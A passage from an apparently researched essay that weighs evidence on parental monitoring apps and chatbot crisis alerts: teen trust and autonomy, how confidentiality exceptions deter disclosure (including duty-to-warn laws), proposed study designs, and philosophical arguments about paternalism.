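The parents' own outlook did predict tracking. Parents who described themselves as more overprotective tracked school, finances and location more often, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.18. Their teenagers' answers showed the same link for school and finances, but not for location. Frequent trackers were also somewhat more likely to see the world as dangerous and to find uncertainty hard to bear. But parents who reported giving more emotional support also checked school records more often, so fear does not fully explain tracking.

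The survey may understate harm for two reasons. Both parent and child had to agree to take part, and a teenager who is furious about tracking may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire alongside the parent who tracks them. The researchers also put depression, anxiety and autonomy frustration into the same model. These tend to occur together, so a model that holds two of them constant may miss part of what all three have in common.

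### Why the two sets of findings differ

The app reviews came from children who felt strongly enough to post one, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that online reviews tend towards extremes. Researchers recruited the Dutch teenagers mostly through their schools, whether or not they had a grievance. The reviews therefore give a lopsided view of how children feel about the apps, although the complaints in them might all be true.

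Tracking has also become normal. When Boele and colleagues compared their 2024 families with 175 families from 2019, the 2024 parents tracked location more often and the teenagers found it more acceptable. In a University of Michigan survey reported by The Daily Progress, a Virginia newspaper, more than half of parents with adult children aged 18 to 25 tracked them through smartphone apps. A girl whose friends all share their locations with their parents has less reason to take her own mother's tracking as an accusation. But tracking isn't necessarily good for her just because she accepts it, since people can get used to things that limit them.

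The most important difference for protective monitoring is what parents can see. Location shows that a boy is at school or at a friend's house, while his messages may show whom he fancies, what he thinks of his father or what he fears about himself. The Digital Wellness Lab cites 2020 figures showing that 49% of American parents of children aged 5 to 11 looked at call records or text messages and 33% tracked location. Boele and colleagues did not ask about phone use, which they say teenagers may regard as more private than school or money. Their reassuring results therefore don't cover the kind of material a chatbot monitor reads. The older studies come closer to covering it, but they are weaker.

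### When trouble comes before the app

Parents may install monitoring software because something has already gone wrong. The monitored children will then have more problems than other children even if the software helps them. Because of this reverse causation, a survey can make it look as if the monitoring led to the problems.

*Daily Parent-Adolescent Digital Exchanges* (Jensen, George and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence that parents behave this way. It found that parents were more likely to call or text to check in on young people who had more behavioural problems. Users of message-reading apps also seem to be an unusual group. Burke and colleagues surveyed parents after a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian. About three-quarters said their child had already received mental health treatment or support, and more than half had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves.

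An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers had serious trouble online last year. Parents install a monitoring app for 120 of those 200 and for 200 of the other 800. Suppose the app cuts the risk of trouble this year by a fifth for every teenager who has it.

| Invented figures | Trouble this year, with app | Trouble this year, without app |
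|---|---|---|
| Had trouble last year | 48 of 120 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| No trouble last year | 16 of 200 (8%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All teenagers | 64 of 320 (20%) | 100 of 680 (15%) |

The app helped teenagers both with and without a history of trouble. The bottom row still shows more trouble among teenagers with the app, because 38% of them have such a history, compared with 12% of the other group. A researcher who saw only that row might conclude that the app was harming them.

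The 2018 survey of 215 pairs can't show whether monitoring came before or after the teenager's bad experiences over the past year, because Ghosh and colleagues asked about both in a single questionnaire. *How parental mediation affects adolescents’ problematic smartphone use* links parental supervision to more problematic phone use and open discussion to less, but the direction of cause is uncertain there too. Parents may supervise because a child already has trouble putting the phone down, and they may find relaxed discussions easier when the child doesn't have that problem.

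Selection can also hide harm. If calm, affectionate families are the quickest to turn on location sharing, their teenagers may seem to be doing as well as others even if tracking does them some harm. The Dutch results could have this bias. Reverse causation, in which teenagers' problems lead parents to track them, seems less likely there because how often parents tracked had more to do with their own fears than with the teenagers' anxiety or depression. Reverse causation is more plausible for apps that read messages, which parents may buy only once they are worried.

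### How good the evidence is on trust, autonomy and risk

None of these researchers randomly assigned families to use an app or tracker, and nearly all measured monitoring and its supposed effects at the same time. The evidence for any effect is therefore not strong, though it is better on some questions than on others.

There is fair evidence that message-reading apps damage some children's trust in their parents. About a quarter of the parents in Burke and colleagues' survey thought an alert had done so. Yet 97% said their overall relationship with the child had improved or stayed the same, so at least a fifth of parents noticed a loss of trust without reporting a worse relationship. A company that asked parents only whether an alert had helped the family would miss that loss.

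Parents have little reason to exaggerate such a loss, which makes the figure more believable, but they were guessing at their children's feelings. How parents responded to the alert may have mattered as much as the monitoring. Nearly a third restricted the child's use of a phone or other device, which the researchers warn a child could take as a punishment. A child who forgave her mother for reading a message about suicide might still resent losing the phone she used to talk to her friends.

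The way parents monitor may matter too. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Balancing online safety and independence* (2025) describes a study of 945 adolescents aged 10 to 18. They were more open about what they did online when their parents monitored their media use but left them some freedom, and tended to hide it when their parents monitored in a controlling way. Adolescents who were more open also tended to be more helpful to others, while those who were more secretive tended to be less helpful. The description matches research by the psychologist Laura Padilla-Walker and colleagues, which controlled for the child's gender, household income and violent media content. Padilla-Walker said in PsyPost's *New psychology research highlights the importance of talking to your kids* (2020) that the data came from a single point in time.

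The study's findings fit what some young people say about monitoring. Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) uses consent to distinguish collaborative oversight from controlling surveillance. But the 945 adolescents were answering questions about their parents' general approach to media, not about tracking apps. Parents may also become controlling after they catch a child hiding something. The evidence that location tracking damages trust is weak, although the quarter of Dutch teenagers who objected to it are an obvious group to ask.

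**Autonomy.** The Dutch survey, which asked teenagers directly and used a proper scale, is fair evidence that tracking of school, money and location does not make most teenagers feel they have lost control of their lives. Most of them seem to have known about the tracking. In a follow-up with 271 parent-teenager pairs, only 4% to 7% of teenagers, depending on the area, thought their parents did not track them when the parents said they did. Teenagers who were wrong about how often their parents checked more often overestimated than underestimated it. No comparable evidence exists for apps that read messages.

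The 2018 survey shows that parents who allow little independence are drawn to monitoring apps. In those homes the app might add to the parents' control, or it might only be a new way to exercise the same control. An app could even give a daughter more freedom if her strict father would otherwise take her phone away. One child gave roughly this reason for liking an app, which had let the child own a tablet without parents constantly looking over the child's shoulder.

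These studies measured how free teenagers feel now. They did not test whether tracked teenagers grow worse at judging danger or asking for help, and there is almost no evidence either way. The count of app features shows that most apps made little attempt to teach these skills, but it doesn't show that the apps prevent teenagers from learning them, since they may learn them elsewhere.

**Risky behaviour.** The evidence that apps and trackers make teenagers either safer or less safe is poor. The American tracking studies found some links with drinking and behavioural problems, but these were either unstable or could be explained by reverse causation. Software that blocks content has a slightly better record than software that only watches, though this is disputed. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which parental control software on a home computer cut the odds of a teenager meeting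 unwanted sexual material by 65%, but also a 2008 study that found no significant effect from technical restrictions.

Younger children may respond differently. The American Academy of Pediatrics cites a study of 1,323 pupils in the third to fifth grades, roughly ages 8 to 11. Pupils whose parents did more to limit their media use and discuss it with them tended to have less screen time and less exposure to violence, which in turn were associated with better sleep and school performance. The study is weak evidence about sixteen-year-olds, or about software that observes without setting any rules.

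A parent who wants to track a child by phone has to give the child a phone, which can have drawbacks that none of these surveys measures. One mother in Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships* liked knowing where her children were, but doubted it was worth the time her son now spent on his phone. She had put off buying one for his younger brother.

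### What better studies would add

*Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age*, a handbook chapter, describes the evidence on parents' monitoring of media as "limited and inconclusive". Studies that follow families over time would improve it, and they can overturn what a single survey suggests. In *A matter of style?*, young adolescents whose parents restricted violent media in a way that respected their autonomy were less aggressive when surveyed, but the researchers found no such relationship over time for this or any other style of restriction. A parent who read only the first result would have had good reason to change their approach, but the change might not have helped.

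In July 2026, Boele and colleagues were still calling for this kind of research on tracking, to learn whether it calms anxious parents or makes them more afraid. Their survey was the first questionnaire of a longer project, so they may be able to answer part of this question themselves. *Associations between youth disclosure, concealment, and autonomy in daily life* (2026) is a suitable model. It used daily diaries to study what adolescents told their parents, what they hid and how free they felt, and examined whether the mother's invasions of privacy made a difference. If researchers also recorded when parents opened a tracking app, they could see whether a child becomes more secretive in the days after a check than on other days.

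Even a diary study can't rule out that something else, such as an argument, prompted both the parent's check and the teenager's secrecy. A randomised trial could, but there seems to be no published trial of a monitoring app or location tracker in families. It would be wrong to withhold help from a teenager in known danger for the sake of an experiment. As with chatbot alerts, researchers could instead recruit undecided families and stagger the start, offering a free subscription to a random half first and to the rest later.

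Such a trial would need about 400 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small change in trust (a fifth of a standard deviation). If only half of the families took up the offer, the average difference between the groups would shrink by half, and the trial would need about 1,600 families in each. The researchers would also have to compare all the families offered the app, including those who never installed it, with all the families who were not offered it. Comparing only the users would bring back the problem of worried parents choosing to monitor.

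A trial designed to detect a drop in suicide attempts would have to be even larger. Burke and colleagues cite figures in which 9% of American high-school students report an attempt. If an app reduced that to 7% over the course of a trial, and every family offered the app used it, researchers would need about 2,900 families in each group to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. They would again have to question the teenagers, because only the families with the app would have alerts to count.

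## What people withhold when a confidant may report them

A monitor that reads a teenager's conversations finds nothing unless she keeps writing about what troubles her, whereas a location tracker works as long as she carries her phone. Doctors and therapists have long had the same difficulty as the conversation monitor, because they must sometimes report what patients tell them in confidence. Researchers were studying how patients react to this decades before chatbots became popular confidants.

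### Teenagers and their doctors

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

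Of the pupils who heard no promise, 39% were willing to talk about sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. Confidentiality made a larger difference to whether they would come back:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
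| Completely confidential | 72% (137 of 190) |

A chatbot that may alert a parent is most like the doctor who named exceptions. Of every 100 pupils, 62 would have returned to that doctor, compared with 72 if the doctor had promised complete secrecy, a loss of about 14%. The same calculation gives the share of disclosure that is withheld, 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share of people who would confide when nobody can report them and *p*₁ is the share who would confide when somebody may. The 14% is only a rough guide to the withheld share, because it concerns return visits to an imaginary doctor.

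The doctor who explained the exceptions to confidentiality still did better than the one who said nothing, though with groups of this size the difference could be due to chance. More than half of the pupils would not have discussed sensitive matters even with a doctor who promised confidentiality. So even a company that dropped its alerts would not hear from everyone in trouble.

Teenagers may also hold back because they don't know the rules. Only about a third of the high-school students surveyed for *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) knew they had a right to confidentiality on some health matters. Among those with a regular doctor, 86% would see that doctor for a physical illness, but only 57% would for questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use that they wanted to keep private.

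A closer parallel to alerting parents comes from *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), in which Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked what the girls would do if their parents had to be told that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. 59% said they would stop using the clinics' sexual health services, give up some of them, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. That figure therefore includes girls who would only delay a test as well as those who would stop using the services entirely.

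In the same survey, 11% of the girls said they would give up or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, even though the questionnaire made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. This smaller number is more worrying for a designer, because a narrow exception to confidentiality can evidently put people off subjects it doesn't cover. A girl who hears that ChatGPT alerts parents about self-harm may also stop asking it about sex or drugs.

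Girls at a clinic have an obvious reason to tell a researcher they would hate such a law. A national survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states found milder reactions, according to the medical news site MDedge. Most said they would keep using the clinic or turn to contraceptives sold without a prescription, such as condoms. About 60% said their parents already knew they used the clinic.

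Those girls have little new to fear from notification. The girls most likely to stay away are presumably those whose parents don't know, and chatbot alerts may likewise deter mainly the teenagers whose parents don't know. An alert is most useful when it tells a parent something new, as it did for about a third of the parents in Burke and colleagues' survey. If the teenagers who have told their parents nothing are also the most likely to stop confiding, a monitor loses more of its value than the average drop in disclosure suggests.

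### Therapists who must warn

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may mean warning that person. Most other states later adopted their own rules, some of which require therapists to warn while others only permit it.

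Critics predicted that patients would stop talking about violent thoughts, which would then go untreated. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. The economist had set out the method in a doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). States adopted their rules in different years, so Edwards could compare each state's homicides before and after, using figures for 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, the model is:

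ln(homicide rate) = *a* × *M* + *b* × *D* + state + year + other factors

*M* is 1 in any state and year where therapists must warn and 0 otherwise. *D* is defined the same way for laws that merely permit a warning. The state term removes lasting differences between states, and the year term removes nationwide changes. The other factors include unemployment, police spending and each state's trend. The estimate of *a* was about 0.05, meaning that states with the duty had about 5% more homicides than they would have had without it. The estimate of *b* was not distinguishable from zero. Without these adjustments the laws would have looked protective, since states that required warnings averaged 6.5 homicides per 100,000 people, against 8.9 in the whole sample.

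Several checks in the dissertation support the result. The laws had a larger effect on killings by people who knew the victim, which a therapist's warning has some chance of preventing. The laws were not associated with homicides in the years before they passed. They also had no consistent effect on manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery. If states had adopted the laws during a general rise in crime, the laws might have seemed to increase those crimes too.

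But Edwards never observed a patient keeping quiet. Therapists may instead have turned dangerous patients away to avoid lawsuits, and the dissertation doesn't establish which happened. A later study, *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018), gives the lawsuit explanation some support. It found signs that making psychiatrists liable for their patients' suicides may do harm, even though that liability doesn't require anyone to break a confidence. A chatbot company could cause a similar harm without alerting anyone about a user, if fear of lawsuits led it to make its software refuse to talk about suicide.

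The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share were the same, killings by that group would have to rise by half for the laws to raise all homicides by 5%. Edwards answers that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people the laws deterred from seeking treatment. The laws would still need to have changed the behaviour of a great many patients.

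Therapists may not have known the laws well enough for that. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) describes a survey in which 76% of psychologists picked the wrong description of their own state's law, though only 10% said they were unsure of their duties. Many thought the duty was broader than it was. If patients everywhere were hearing exaggerated warnings, a researcher could learn little from the official date of a state's law about when its patients became more guarded. Legal scholars disagree about the laws too. Edwards counts 33 states with a mandatory duty and an earlier review counted 27, partly because Edwards includes states whose courts had only said that they would impose one in a suitable case.

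Edwards cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become less willing to discuss violence, and a 1993 survey in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to be rid of the liability.

Edwards later studied suicide. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013) reports about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws and no such effect among adults. The laws concern threats to other people, so a suicidal teenager had little reason to fear them. Perhaps teenagers assumed that the duty covered more than it did, as some of the girls in Wisconsin seem to have done. But if the threat of a report silences patients, it is odd that the paper found no effect among adults, and the teenage increase could have some other cause. Edwards's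 studies are a good reason to worry that patients will stay silent, but they don't support a reliable estimate of how much patients will withhold.

The way a therapist gives a warning also seems to matter. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand either did not harm the relationship or helped it, while warnings given without discussion damaged it. The patients might have given a different account. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature takes the more open approach by warning the user first.

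### Adults who confide in chatbots

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most were not cut off from professional help, since 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. They turned to AI mainly because telling a person had a cost:

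| Reason for turning to AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Feared what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

One participant who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's feared that nobody would watch him during a hospital stay.

An alert worries somebody and may start a process that the user can't stop, which is what many of these people were trying to avoid. Nearly three times as many wanted to spare other people as feared the consequences of telling a professional. A promise never to involve a hospital would therefore not remove the most common reason for silence, and a user might most dread an alert to a loving friend.

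The researchers also asked participants to imagine a user telling a chatbot that they were thinking of suicide and partly wanted to act on it. Participants ranked six possible replies from best (1) to worst (6). Three replies continued the conversation or tailored it to the user, and the other three offered crisis resources or handed the user over to a human. The researchers scored each participant by subtracting the average rank of the resource and handoff replies from the average rank of the conversational ones. Scores could range from +3 (5 − 2), for a participant who put the resource and handoff replies in the top three places, to −3, for one who put them in the bottom three.

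| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 |

A score of +1.30 means that the resource and handoff replies had an average rank of 2.85 and the conversational ones 4.15. At +0.07, the two kinds ranked almost equally. So the people at highest risk were, on average, much less enthusiastic than those at lower risk, but they were indifferent rather than opposed. A designer who tested a crisis feature only on healthy volunteers would overestimate how much the people who needed it would welcome it.

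The score combines suggesting support with connecting the user to a human, and participants felt very differently about the two. Almost everyone whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support (97.9%) thought it should do so. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. They also rated the importance of crisis detection at an average of 4.16 out of 5, and of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34. Many of them seem to want a chatbot to notice danger and offer help, but disagree about whether it should bring in someone else. Even the handoff to a human took place within the user's own conversation, and a person might accept that and still object to a message sent to her mother.

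For some users, a chatbot may be the only confidant available in a crisis. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Like Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, they often did so because they feared burdening others, and also because they lacked access to professionals. The researchers interviewed 16 mental health experts too, who stressed that people in a crisis need contact with other people. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should make a user more prepared to take a positive step, such as reaching out to another person.

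These accounts suggest that a woman who cannot reach a therapist and won't wake a friend at three in the morning would have nowhere obvious to go if she stopped trusting the chatbot. The sample was small, though, and included only people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, so it excluded anyone who had kept away for fear of a report. The larger survey excluded them too.

### Confidences that parents do not see

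If a teenager stopped confiding in a chatbot, her parents would probably not notice. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 Reddit posts about young people's AI companions from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums in *What Parents Can See*. They used a language model to sort the posts by topic after checking its accuracy against human coders. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, and parents in 5%. Parents worried most about sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, which came up in 47% of their posts and 6% of the teenagers'.

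The researchers attribute the difference to what a parent can observe from outside the conversation. A boy who chats until two in the morning looks tired the next day, and a sexual message stands out when his father scrolls through the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend leaves no such sign, because it looks like any other chat. Parents mostly described restricting use or supervising it, often by reading logs, though one mother knew that her daughter was deleting them.

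The percentages make the comparison look more exact than it is. Parents tend to post when they have discovered something alarming, and some were writing about small children. The language model's labels also matched human coders' labels only moderately on which posts described emotional support as a benefit. The explanation is still plausible, and both sides of the argument about monitoring can use it. Software that reads every message might catch despair that a parent skimming the log would miss. But if the software makes the teenager more guarded, her parents have no record of what she used to confide and so can't tell that she has stopped.

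### From stated fears to behaviour

Most of this evidence is what people say they would do. The pupils in California were judging a voice on a tape, and the girls in Wisconsin were reacting to a rule that did not yet exist. People in a crisis may behave differently. A girl who has calmly decided never to mention self-harm to ChatGPT may type it anyway on a bad night, because she needs to tell someone and the chatbot is there. Edwards's figures do reflect behaviour, but they are counts of deaths and don't measure what anyone told a therapist.

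Users will also hold back because of a monitor only if they know about it and remember it. The pupils in Ford and colleagues' study had just heard what the doctor said about confidentiality, whereas a teenager who linked her account in September may have forgotten about the monitor by March. But we can't count on her forgetting, since hardly any of the Dutch teenagers in Boele and colleagues' study were unaware that their parents tracked them. People can also hold back because of mistaken beliefs. An adult who has never named a trusted contact may still do so after reading that AI companies sometimes refer users to the police. Some of the teenagers in Berkane and colleagues' sample were already worried that chats resembling therapy lack the confidentiality of a clinic.

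With Trusted Contact, a user may not think about the feature until ChatGPT warns her, after she has already said something alarming. The warning may still deter her from making the next such disclosure. A study that looked only at people's first crisis after the feature began would not detect this later effect.

Some people may want someone to find out. The teenagers in West Virginia who most wanted their parents to monitor them also told their parents the least. A boy who cannot bring himself to talk to his father might type what he feels because he knows his father will get an alert. If enough people did this, *p*₁ would be higher than *p*₀ and the withheld share would be negative. An average near zero could therefore hide the fact that some people disclose less when monitored and others disclose more.

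Some people avoid the monitor without going silent. A teenager might move to another chatbot and keep whatever comfort she got from confiding, but her mother would no longer get an alert. Or she might stay and write only that she is tired of everything, hoping that the chatbot will understand and the monitor won't flag it. Such vague wording would lower the monitor's sensitivity without reducing the number of people who confide. Both responses would look much like silence in the company's records, although the harm to the girl differs in each case.

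### How to measure withheld disclosure

Ford and colleagues varied the promise of confidentiality but measured only intentions. Varadarajan and colleagues questioned people who had actually confided in chatbots, but did not vary whether anyone could report them. A direct test would recruit people at some risk and randomly give half of them a chatbot that may alert a contact and the rest the same chatbot without alerts. Every week, researchers would ask everyone whether they had felt suicidal and, if so, whether they had told the chatbot. Among those who had felt suicidal, the share who told it would be *p*₁ in the group with alerts and *p*₀ in the group without.

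Suppose that, among participants who had felt suicidal, 40% told the chatbot without alerts and 30% told the one with them, so the withheld share was 25%. The researchers would need about 360 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If about half of all participants had suicidal thoughts during the study, as in Varadarajan and colleagues' sample over a year, the researchers would have to recruit about 700 for each group.

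Participants may keep quiet about suicidal feelings in the weekly questionnaire, as they do with the chatbot, if they know that researchers may have to act on what they learn. Survey researchers can address this by asking each participant to toss a coin in private. She answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she has felt suicidal and kept it from the chatbot. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but in a group of 100, the coin should produce about 50 "yes" answers. If 54 people say "yes", the extra four came from the 50 whose coins landed tails, so about 8% of the whole group had hidden suicidal feelings from the chatbot.

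The coin makes answering safer but the results much less precise. To detect a rise from 8% to 12%, researchers would need about 9,700 people in each group, compared with about 900 if they could ask outright and trust the answers. They would also have to offer crisis support to everyone, since they would not know who needed it. A study of that size would be hard for a university to run but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

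A company could also measure withholding by experiment, without questioning anyone. It could keep alerts on for every linked teenager and show a randomly chosen half a short reminder of them at the start of a conversation. The two groups should contain equal numbers of distressed teenagers, so if the software flagged 10 in every 1,000 without the reminder and 8 in every 1,000 with it, the reminder would have suppressed about a fifth of the signs of danger. Nobody would lose existing protection, though the company would have to stop the test if reminded teenagers began to hold back. The result would still understate withholding, because teenagers who remember the alerts unprompted would keep quiet in both groups.

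## Deciding when to protect people against their wishes

A company can run an experiment to measure how much its alerts discourage people from speaking openly, but the experiment can't settle whether it is acceptable to send an alert about someone who has asked the company not to. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I've decided to kill myself tonight. Please don't tell anyone." The designer had to decide months earlier what the system would do with such a message, without knowing who would send it.

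### Whether it is paternalism at all

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise serve her interests, values or good.

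An alert about the message above seems to meet all three conditions. It takes the decision about who knows away from the user, it goes against what she asked for, and its purpose is her safety. If she had genuinely agreed to such alerts in advance, the second condition might not be met. An alert sent because she had threatened someone else would not meet the third. It would also be easier to defend, because even the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted force to prevent harm to others. He thought an adult's own good never justified forcing her.

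The word "only" in the third condition is a problem, as Dworkin recognises. A company may send the alert partly for the user's sake and partly to avoid a lawsuit. On a strict reading, the second motive means the alert isn't paternalistic, but that doesn't make the alert easier to defend, because if the company overrode the user's wishes to protect itself, it can't excuse the alert by saying it was for her own good.

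It is harder to say whether monitoring limits autonomy when it produces no alert. Dworkin describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from her husband, who may be suicidal, and asks whether she has limited his liberty or autonomy at all. Software that reads a conversation and flags nothing seems to interfere even less, because a user who doesn't know about it types what she would have typed anyway.

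Observation may still interfere, for two reasons. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and a company that reads in secret withholds something most people would want to know before they confided. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader first condition, which interference with someone's decision-making can meet even if she remains free to act. That condition may also cover open monitoring, because a girl who knows about the software can no longer choose to tell a chatbot something in private. It doesn't matter much whether she would have done so. Grill (2018) points out in *Paternalism towards Children* that a person with no interest in smoking can still object to being stopped from smoking for her own good.

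The best objection is that this would count almost any watching as interference. Swimmers may behave differently because a lifeguard is on duty, but few people would say he interferes with them before he blows his whistle. The swimmers can see him, though, and they aren't telling him anything private. Whether observation interferes seems to depend on how private the material is and whether the person knows who can see it. A designer can therefore treat open observation by software as a small interference, and secret observation or reading by staff as a larger one.

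Even a small interference needs its own justification, because most of the people it affects are in no danger. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects. A chatbot monitor does this because it reads everyone's conversations to protect a few people.

### Whether the choice is the person's own

In Mill's famous example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so an onlooker cannot warn him. A soft paternalist would let the onlooker hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to die, the onlooker must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks the onlooker may sometimes stop him even then.

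The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. He thought that if a person's choice is not voluntary enough, it is no more her own than a stranger's choice would be, so stopping her does not override her will. Grill lists five things that Feinberg thought could make a choice less voluntary: incompetence, coercion, subtle manipulation, ignorance or mistake, and temporary distortions such as fatigue, drugs or extreme time pressure. But a voluntary choice can still be foolish. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's remark that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else".

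A suicidal crisis resembles the bridge case in some ways. Severe depression can distort judgement, and a person may act in a state that would have passed within days. She may also be wrong about the facts. Many of the adults in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey turned to a chatbot because they did not want to burden anyone, and someone who believes her family would be happier without her is probably as mistaken as the man who thinks the bridge is safe. Stopping her wrongly may give her a miserable night and damage her trust, whereas failing to stop her could result in her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, since we all know we could become depressed, we might all agree in advance to short interventions against suicide, to find out whether depression was the cause and to try to treat it.

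The comparison is weaker in other ways. The man at the bridge lacks a single fact, and once he has it, the onlooker can find out whether he still wants to cross. A suicidal woman usually knows that suicide will kill her. If her choice isn't voluntary, her state of mind is the more likely reason, and a stranger can't check that with one question. The wish to die shouldn't be treated as proof that her mind is disturbed, because then no suicidal choice could count as voluntary, and soft paternalism would allow everything that hard paternalism does.

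Feinberg's standard avoids this circle by comparing a person with her own undistorted state. This works well for a woman who was cheerful a month ago and now wants to die, but it helps much less with a man who has been depressed since he was fifteen, because nobody knows what he would want if he were well.

The onlooker may hold the man just long enough to find out what the man knows, and he needs to do so only because they share no language. A chatbot can ask the user, so soft paternalism supports asking first and sending an alert only if the answer leaves real doubt or the user stops replying. An alert is also harder to undo than physical restraint, because the user's mother, for example, can't forget what she has read.

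A company that would send the alert even if it were certain that the user had chosen freely is a hard paternalist. Its position may be right, but the bridge example doesn't support it, so the company should defend the view that a competent adult may not refuse to have her life saved.

### The insult in overriding someone's judgement

Dworkin's definition describes what the paternalist does to someone's freedom, but Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong place the wrong mainly in the attitude behind the act. Shiffrin holds that the paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly hers to control, because he thinks his own is better. Quong holds that the paternalist acts for a person's good because he doubts that she can look after her own interests in the situation, and so fails to treat her as a free and equal citizen.

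Either account explains why a kind and successful intervention can still be humiliating. Imagine a forty-year-old woman who has lived with depression for twenty years and knows that her sister panics. She tells a chatbot about a bad night, and the company alerts her sister. Even if no harm follows, the company has treated her as unable to make a decision she understood much better than it did.

A low opinion of someone's judgment may be accurate, and acting on it need not mean treating her as an inferior. A climber with altitude sickness may insist on going higher, and a companion who turns her round does so because he thinks she is ill and would do the same for him. A suicidal person may be in a similar condition for a few hours, and she might be more hurt to learn later that a company had noticed and done nothing than to learn that it had intervened.

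A company can also say that it isn't judging the user. It doesn't know which of the people who write such messages are in danger, so it alerts someone about all of them. This is a fair defence, but only for a company that has tried to find out. If a competent person's refusal matters, the company should at least ask her about it before setting it aside. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature partly does this by suggesting that the user reach out to her trusted contact herself, which lets her act on her own judgement first.

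Insult also cannot be all that is wrong. If a company alerts the sister purely because it fears a lawsuit, it has formed no view of the woman's judgement, but she has no reason to prefer this to an alert sent because the company doubted her judgement.

### Children and the adults they will become

These accounts seem to apply differently to children. Sládeček discusses Quong's view using the example of a parent who wants a child to eat healthy food and might use coercion, offer rewards or get rid of the junk food. On Quong's view, the parent is being paternalistic if they act because they believe the child can't yet reason or decide well enough independently. That belief is plainly true of a four-year-old, and hardly an insult, but it may be false of a seventeen-year-old.

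Some philosophers deny that being a child is enough to justify overriding someone's wishes. Noggle's *Special Agents* argues that if children are persons, parents' authority over them needs a justification, because the same treatment of an adult would be oppression. Grill thinks that from about the age of seven most children's wills work much like an adult's, and notes that Feinberg thought children acquire many or most of an adult's liberties by "ten or twelve". Being young also doesn't make every choice involuntary. Of Feinberg's five factors, only ignorance affects children more than adults for reasons beyond how adults treat them, and exhaustion and time pressure may affect adults more.

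Grill still accepts a good deal of interference with children, because they are less prudent and so have more to gain from it, and because they are used to it, so it carries less stigma. In later work discussed in *Leave them kids alone* (Bagattini, 2025), Grill argues that the same reasons for respecting a person's wishes apply at every age, though their weight may vary. Harry Brighouse, whom Bagattini also discusses, gives children less say than Grill does, holding that adults must listen to a child's opinion but may treat it as advice. Bagattini objects that Brighouse's view makes it seem that nothing of moral value is lost when adults override a child, and that Grill pays too little attention to how unstable a young person's capacities can be.

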